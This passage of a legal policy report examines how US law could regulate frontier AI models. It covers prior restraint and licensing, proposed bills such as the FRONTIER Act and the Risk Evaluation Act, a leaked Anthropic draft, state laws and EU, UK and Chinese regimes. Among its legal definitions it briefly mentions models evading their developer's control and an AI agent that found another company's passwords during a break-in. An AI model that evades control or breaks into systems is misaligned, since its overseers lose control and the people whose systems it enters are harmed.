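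The decision suggests that the Court will trust Congress's judgment about a foreign threat even when a very large amount of speech is at stake, and The Nation (2025) called it very good news for AI regulation. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. The law dealt with a company under a foreign adversary's control, and the app could keep operating under a new owner. Neither would be true of a law that stopped an American company from publishing its own model.

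### Safeguards for a licensing law

A requirement to get a licence before speaking is a prior restraint, because it stops speech before anyone has shown it to be harmful. Courts are more sceptical of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech, but they allow some.

The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a censorship board, and a Baltimore exhibitor was convicted of showing one without doing so. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because a cinema owner could wait months for a decision. It held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that any restraint before a judge rules must be brief, and that the censor must prove its case. The Court later relaxed these rules for permits that do not depend on content, such as those for large events in Chicago's parks. Officials who issue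 such permits must still have clear standards, and applicants must still be able to go to court.

The same precautions could be built into a law on weights:

- **Narrow standards.** The statute would list the abilities that trigger review, such as breaking into hardened networks without human help, and the test results that count as evidence. A standard like "contrary to the national interest" would let officials block a model because they disliked its politics.
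- **Deadlines.** Officials would have perhaps 30 days to decide, and the developer could publish if they missed the date. Under the voluntary order of June 2026, nothing happens automatically when the 30 days end.
- **Prompt judicial review.** The government would have to go to court quickly to keep a model off the market, and prove the danger there. A judge could see classified test results in private. Congress would have to write this in specially, since ECRA switches off ordinary review.

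Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice for a government that wants its law to last, because the protections slow it down somewhat, but without them it could lose the whole system in court several years later. They would also help a developer whose application had stalled.

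Commentators disagree about how hard the courts would make it to regulate AI models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releases would probably survive a court challenge even if the First Amendment applies. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should uphold laws like SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers either to certify that a model could not do things like help create a mass-casualty biological weapon, or to take precautions against such use.

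Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, is much more hostile to regulation. He argues that most current proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors or on expert advice from AI, restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny. His argument leaves legislators with a difficult choice when they draft a law on dual-use models. A rule that forbids a model to explain how to make nerve agent is precise but singles out content. A rule about who may hold the weights of any powerful model avoids that problem but burdens far more legitimate use. Courts would probably accept the precise rule for weapons of mass destruction, where the government's interest is strongest. A similar rule for cybersecurity looks riskier, because professionals routinely publish details of software flaws so that others can fix them.

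### Can a law forbid dangerous instructions?

The First Amendment protects much speech about violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking "revengeance" on the government. A state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

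This test is poorly suited to technical instructions. A recipe for a toxin contains no call to act, and someone may use it years later. If *Brandenburg* were the only test, a government could hardly ever punish a person for supplying such a recipe.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of murder victims sued Paladin, the publisher of a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man*, for aiding and abetting murder. A man had hired a killer to murder his former wife and their disabled son at their home in Maryland. The killer followed many of the manual's instructions and also shot the boy's nurse. Paladin accepted, for the purposes of its defence, that it had intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect Paladin in those circumstances. It reasoned that *Brandenburg* concerns abstract advocacy, while this book gave detailed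 help with a crime to readers whom the publisher meant to help. Paladin settled before trial.

Like *Rice*, the federal law on weapons instruction, section 842(p), depends on the teacher's intent or knowledge. Courts would probably uphold a similar law that punished a person for using an AI system to write attack plans for someone he knew to be a terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The ban applied only to people who worked with or for such a group, so it did not restrict independent speech.

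Courts would probably strike down a law that punished anyone who distributed information about dangerous pathogens, whatever their purpose. Such a law would cover medical journals, university courses and a chatbot's answer to a worried parent.

AI companies fall between these cases. No developer is likely to concede what Paladin conceded, and a general-purpose model has millions of innocent uses, whereas the court doubted that *Hit Man* had many. A company that trained a model on attack methods and advertised it to criminals would closely resemble Paladin. For other developers, a duty to take reasonable precautions against specified weapons uses would be easier to defend in court than a law making it a crime to give dangerous answers, because the duty would apply to how a company builds and tests its product. A developer could still object that the duty forces its model to withhold information.

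The government would need stronger proof to block publication than to punish it afterwards. Mark and Scher conclude that if the government classified AI research as it classifies nuclear secrets, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 a federal judge thought that the government had met such a test, and temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information. A court order against open weights could fail just as easily, since one copy on a foreign server would keep them available.

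### Refused operators, private records and delegated power

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits what the government may do to an operator, but not what a private developer may do. So a researcher whom Anthropic turns down has no constitutional claim unless officials made the decision.

If officials made the decision, the researcher must show that they took away something that already belonged to him, such as a licence or a paid contract. A new applicant usually cannot show this, unless the law entitles everyone who meets its criteria to approval. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The same advice would work for operators.

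National security does not remove the right to a fair process. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A bank that lost access to a cyber model could ask for the same, though it would probably not see the intelligence behind the decision.

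The Fourth Amendment also affects vetting. It forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't bind private companies, so a developer may read its customers' conversations if its terms allow this. If a law ordered the company to search every conversation for the police, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and apply the amendment to its searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The same reasoning should protect months of private conversations with a chatbot, which reveal at least as much. A customer's name and billing address have much less protection.

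Companies have rights over their records too. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2015 because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they had to comply. A law that let officials inspect a developer's customer list would need to give the developer that chance.

Congress also cannot hand all of its lawmaking power to an agency. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has rarely found that a statute failed this test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the charges that pay for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. The challengers wanted Congress to set a maximum amount, but the majority thought it was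 enough that the law defined who should benefit and what services the money could buy.

An AI statute that named the dangers and the factors to consider would very probably survive a court challenge to its delegation of power. In 1991 the Court allowed the attorney general to ban new drugs temporarily, with prison for people who make them, so Congress could even let an agency add new AI abilities to a controlled list within weeks. The justices accept delegation most readily in foreign affairs. According to NAAG, Justice Thomas would let Congress delegate nearly anything except the power to set the conditions on which people lose life, liberty or property. Even on that view, it would be safest for Congress to define the crimes and leave technical details, such as test scores, to the agency.

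### The strongest challenge to each power

| Power | Strongest legal challenge | How a statute could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Export control over use of a model on American servers | Congress has not clearly treated ordinary use as an export | Name remote access in the statute, and specify which abilities and foreign users it covers |
| Export control over published weights | A licence to publish is a prior restraint on speech | Set narrow technical standards and a short deadline, and make the government prove its case in court |
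| Criminal liability | The law punishes information that people have a right to share | Require intent to help a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |
| Vetting by the government | Officials refuse or remove an operator on secret grounds | Publish the criteria, give written reasons and the unclassified evidence, and allow an appeal to a court |

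## What would new legislation add?

A new federal statute could make every leading developer disclose its risk assessments and accept outside checks. It could also give the government a clear power, with published limits, to stop a dangerous model. Three proposals take different approaches. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. A Senate bill would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in federal testing. A draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026 would require the government to convince a judge before stopping a model.

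### Which models and risks the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they had released in June. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that the draft was 269 pages long and covered the workforce as well as model safety. The July bill keeps only the rules on the most capable models.

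The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the repealed export entry for model weights. The bill also counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward this total. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a small distilled model that kept a larger model's hacking skill could fall outside the law.

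The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
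- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Thousands of separate small frauds would not qualify, however large the total loss. The definition also excludes information that people can already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to what rival models can do, but a developer could not use that argument to claim this exclusion. It might still argue that help from a freely downloadable model is "publicly available".

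### Duties that grow with the company

The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, no later than its release; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; regularly report risks from internal use |
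| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened. Incidents include the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

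The rule might have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agent activity behind OpenAI's internal alert of June 27 counted as a loss of control, the company would have had to report it to the government by June 30, ten days before an agent found Hugging Face's passwords.

The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a single violation would cost it less than 1% of its revenue. The attorney general could also seek a court order to comply, which would probably worry such a company more.

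### Private verifiers with a federal licence

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Once licensed, it would have access to its client's unredacted records and report on the client at least every six months. The client would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended fixes.

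King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

The standard is loose. A verifier must decide whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic and reach opposite conclusions. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work is losing the licence. A negative report does not stop a release. The verifier can only criticise the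 developer's plans and, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects on free-speech grounds to combining federal standards with outside verifiers. It fears that developers would restrict lawful speech by their models to satisfy an aggressive auditor, and suggests limiting the rules to listed catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk largely does this.

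### How the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model

The secretary could suspend or restrict a model on finding that its development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. The process works like this:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary can act on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
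2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. **Final order.** This requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

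A company that violates an order faces up to $10 million a day in penalties, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Under the bill, Secretary Lutnick would have had to explain the threat in his June order to Anthropic, state the conditions for lifting the ban and send a copy to Congress within three days. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final one follows. A ban as short as the 18-day one in June could end without any judge considering whether the secretary had the facts right.

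The word "imminent" is also a weaker limit than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable risk of harm. A secretary could therefore argue that a dangerous ability in a released model is a present risk even if nobody is known to be planning an attack.

In return, the bill makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. That would limit the use of export powers but perhaps not rule it out, because a future secretary could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and call it a separate ground.

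### Federal testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill's text is broader and weaker than the description in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which said the bill would bar a model from the market until it meets the required safety criteria.

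The bill would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, to hand over its code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test the model, describe its risks and recommend precautions. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even if its test results were terrible.

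The main purpose is to inform later laws. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, with proposals on licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has published a broader draft bill with a section on an evaluation programme of the same name.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the bill provides no new money, and that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow. The bill's statement of purposes suggests the sponsors would answer that Congress should regulate on the basis of test results. That is a reasonable reply to the concern about growth, but it leaves the testing without new funding. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't specify how much a developer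 must participate before releasing its model, so a short-staffed department could delay releases that it has no power to reject.

### Anthropic's draft would put a judge first

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

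Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending one. Outside evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

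Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". But Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

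*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to existing laws on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise it.

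Mowshowitz answers that a mistake with a leading AI model, unlike most workplace dangers, may be impossible to undo. He adds that the workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a false alarm could keep a safe model offline for 45 days, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave a dangerous model available while a judge studied the evidence. After the June order, Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own design, but that design also fits better with the rule of prompt court review in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case. Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary act at once and making the order expire within a few days unless a judge extended it.

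Cimino also said that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". That is hard to reconcile with a clause barring other officials from suspending a model. If export controls survive, a secretary who expected to lose in court could send another is-informed letter instead.

### A model that can attack power grids

Suppose an American company released a closed model in March. In May an outside evaluator finds that it can guide a moderately skilled attacker through taking over the control systems of electricity substations. Nobody has attacked yet, but a long winter blackout could easily kill more than 50 people. The three proposals would work as follows:

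| | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials hear of it | The verifier must alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal tests before release might have found it | The evaluator must report within 72 hours of completing its assessment |
| Who can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
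| On what evidence | A preliminary judgment, then a written finding | Does not apply | The department's own proof of a foreseeable and imminent risk |
| How fast | The same day, if the danger is too urgent for notice | Does not apply | Whenever the judge rules |
| How the developer can object | A hearing, then a court once there is a final order | No appeal procedure | In court, before any ban |

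The two 72-hour deadlines work differently. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that noticed a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary issue a narrow order, such as one that restricts only requests about industrial control systems or limits the model to certain categories of users. A utility could then keep using the model to find its own weaknesses.

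The Energy Department already works with utilities on grid security, so it might run the best tests of the three. Its bill lists threats to critical infrastructure among the incidents to test for. But once a cooperative developer has released the model, the department could only ask the developer to stop offering it. Another agency might issue an export order, but that would cut off foreign users and leave an attacker in the United States with full access.

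In practice the developer would probably act first under any of these laws, since it could block the dangerous requests within hours. If it had published the model's weights, a FRONTIER order would cover modified versions of the model and bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it. The order could close the official download page, and perhaps remove copies on partner platforms, but it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who already had the weights.

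### What the states already require

The state laws work mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the law partly because competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their voluntary safety measures.

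New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar safety plans, allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers passed a third measure, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, while opponents of AI regulation were trying to prevent a federal framework, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a "closely related" frontier-safety statute.

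States have very little power over exports because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma, because the law interfered with the flexible control over Burma sanctions that Congress had given the president. California can make a developer publish its safety plan before releasing a model, but it could not require a licence to send the weights to India or decide which foreigners may use the model.

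### What federal pre-emption would remove

Pre-emption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The June discussion draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought such broad pre-emption made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower, though it has no end date. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk:

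- what developers disclose
- outside audits
- incident reports

The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate deployers and users, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Most ordinary negligence suits would therefore probably survive. California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, since it is not among the three subjects. That matters because the July bill has no whistleblower protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft did.

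States would keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general could ask to receive federal incident reports and could sue developers for the federal penalties. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends pre-emption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The federal duties mostly match or exceed California's.

The timing is a more serious problem. As introduced, the bill sets no later start date for pre-emption, so pre-emption would take effect when the president signed the bill. Developers would have a year to publish their federal risk plans, and the licensed verifiers would start later still. During that year, a developer might have no legal duty to produce a risk plan. Congress could fix this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty began.

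Anthropic's draft would pre-empt state rules on much the same subjects and, according to Hashim, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This was hard to reconcile with the company's position in June, reported by Quartz (2026), that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. Cimino promised to rewrite the clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Stanciuc quotes the company's admission that the wording was "not precise enough".

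### Should releasing a model require a licence?

None of these proposals would require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and require large developers to register, but the Commerce Department could not refuse a complete registration. The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to requiring approval.

Supporters of statutory licensing point out that the government already controls some releases without published rules. A statute could set out the standard developers must meet, require written reasons for a refusal and let developers appeal. Mowshowitz thinks officials need the power to act first, but he also wants a formal process that a developer could quickly challenge in court, because the improvised June order damaged trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against the present system, but how well it supports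 licensing depends on the standard Congress writes. A test as vague as "benefits outweigh risks" would leave developers guessing much as they do now.

Delay is the opponents' most practical objection. A 90-day review, like the one in the draft order that President Trump rejected in May, could use up an American developer's whole lead over the best Chinese open model. Defenders would also wait longer for better tools. Congress could limit the harm from delay by setting a short deadline and letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

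Licensing also tends to favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests and legal work cost $20 million a year, they would take 40% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million and 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $20 billion. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act deal with most of this problem. The current secret framework also favours large companies.

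Open-weight models are the hardest case. A careful official would demand more proof of safety from their developers than from a company that can switch its model off. Some open models might never qualify, and researchers would lose models they can study and modify freely. The FRONTIER Act is milder and treats the release of an existing model's weights as a major change that requires a new risk assessment. The Risk Evaluation Act counts open release as deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing programme before releasing the weights.

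A licensing requirement is easiest to defend if it covers only a few abilities that officials can test for and that no available model already has. Requiring a licence for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would delay many harmless releases.

### What the bills leave out, and their prospects

The three proposals barely address two of the functions examined here. None makes it a crime for a user to misuse a model or expands export controls. None requires developers to vet operators or gives developers access to FBI records, although a FRONTIER order could exclude whole categories of users. Congress is considering new crimes and the Remote Access Security Act separately. The FRONTIER Act would affect exports only by limiting when officials may use other powers to stop a model.

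LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with cosponsors from both parties. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor on record.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Before the vote, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. In the Senate, two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, were close to proposing a bill. Newsquawk, a financial news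 service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold.

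## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China divide these powers?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China all have statutes on dual-use exports and on hacking. Only the EU also has a law that lets officials inspect the most powerful general-purpose models and order developers to withdraw them. The UK tests models by agreement with their developers, and China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public.

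| | Exports | Misuse | Access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Dual-Use Regulation, with licences from member states | National criminal laws that meet EU minimum rules | AI Act | No export entry for model weights |
| UK | Export Control Act 2002 | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Voluntary agreements | No general power to demand or withdraw a model |
| China | Export Control Law and technology export catalogue | Criminal Law | Registration of public services, and real-name rules for users | Models that a company uses only internally |

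### European export rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, requires exporters in every member state to have a licence to export the items listed in its Annex I. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export, and so does "making available in an electronic form" such items to them. A French developer that puts a weights file on a server for a Brazilian customer may therefore have exported it before the customer downloads it.

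But Annex I, as the Commission revised it in September 2025, has no entry for model weights. The nearest entries cover software specially designed to create or control hacking tools, not general-purpose models that happen to be good at hacking. CEPA, a think tank, reported in 2024 that the Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls. The Commission has less freedom than BIS had when it wrote an entry for weights, because it may amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states or the EU have accepted in international export control groups. Even a new entry would probably not cover open weights, since the annex exempts software and technology in the public domain.

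The regulation has a catch-all clause for unlisted items. A national authority can require a licence by informing the exporter that an item may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that carry them, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. This works much like an American is-informed letter, but the permitted grounds are narrower and would not cover a criminal gang that wanted a model for ransomware.

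A member state can fill that gap on its own by banning exports of unlisted items, or requiring a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must give its reasons to the Commission and the other member states. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for advanced chip-making machines. If France did the same for model weights, German exporters would need a licence only if their own authority told them that a particular export raised a security or human rights concern.

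National authorities also decide individual licence applications. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a licensing decision may depend on intelligence that a government does not want to share. A licence from one country is valid across the EU, so one lenient authority could weaken controls for every member state. To limit this risk, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical deal, and consult that state if so. The authority can still approve the export, but must explain why.

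The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export. An Indian engineer employed in Paris could open a weights file without an export licence, even if weights were on the list. The regulation does cover some technical help given to visitors who live abroad, but only for listed items and the dangerous uses in the catch-all clause.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, treats some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". It presumes this of any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach, so it could include a distilled model that kept a larger one's hacking skill, which the American bill might miss.

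Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

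The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.2 billion. The powers extend to American developers that offer models in Europe. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is enough to justify a fine.

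The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice", and plans to use its formal powers if those dialogues fail. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting their duties. The daily work may therefore look quite similar to the American testing agreements, but if a European developer refuses, a published statute sets out what officials may do next.

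The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, may not have enough people, and its power to examine models is of limited use without enough experts to test them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

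The AI Act regulates the European market, so it does not replace export control. If the Commission ordered a French developer to withdraw a model from that market, the Act would not stop the company from offering it in Brazil.

### Why crimes stay national

The EU has no general criminal code, but its treaties allow it to set minimum rules for serious cross-border crimes, including computer crime. Member states then write the offences, prosecute suspects and run the prisons. A 2013 directive requires the member states bound by it to punish serious cases of intentional hacking. They must also make it a crime to sell or distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the seller intends buyers to use them that way.

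The AI Act bans some kinds of AI system. Since December 2, 2026, the bans have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine. Sending a user to prison for making such images still requires a national criminal law.

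### The United Kingdom

The UK's Export Control Act 2002 replaced emergency powers dating from 1939 and lets ministers control electronic transfers of technology as well as shipments of goods. Ministers can add an item to the control list by order, without a new Act, if exporting it could harm national security or help serious crime abroad. In 2024 they added quantum computers and some chip technology, but not model weights.

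Ministers have less freedom over published material, because the Act forbids them to restrict ordinary scientific communication, or making information available to the public, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than needed. An order against open weights would have to meet that test in court. In the United States, a developer would have to rely on the First Amendment for similar protection.

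Brexit left the UK with two sets of dual-use rules. Great Britain kept an amended version of the EU's older regulation. *NTE 2021/12 new dual use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, confirms that the EU's newer regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland. A developer in Belfast therefore has to follow changes to the EU's list, but one in London does not.

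The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access to computers and deliberate or reckless damage to them. Under the Act, supplying a program while believing that someone will probably use it for hacking is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. This offence could help with sellers who don't ask what customers plan to do, whom American prosecutors have struggled to deal with. Someone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and sold copies to ransomware gangs could be guilty without joining any attack. It is less clear whether the offence covers someone who rents out access to the model, because the customer never receives a copy.

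British, EU and Chinese hacking laws are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a network on its own because, like American law, they generally require a person who knew of the intrusion or intended it.

Britain has gone furthest in criminalising a type of AI tool. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors need not show that anyone has used the tool to make an image. The definition covers a version of a general-purpose model that someone has fine-tuned for this purpose, but not the general-purpose model itself, even if a user misuses it.

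Testers would themselves commit a crime if they got a model to produce such an image, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise developers and child-protection groups to run these tests. A developer's permission would not have protected testers, because no company can waive the criminal law.

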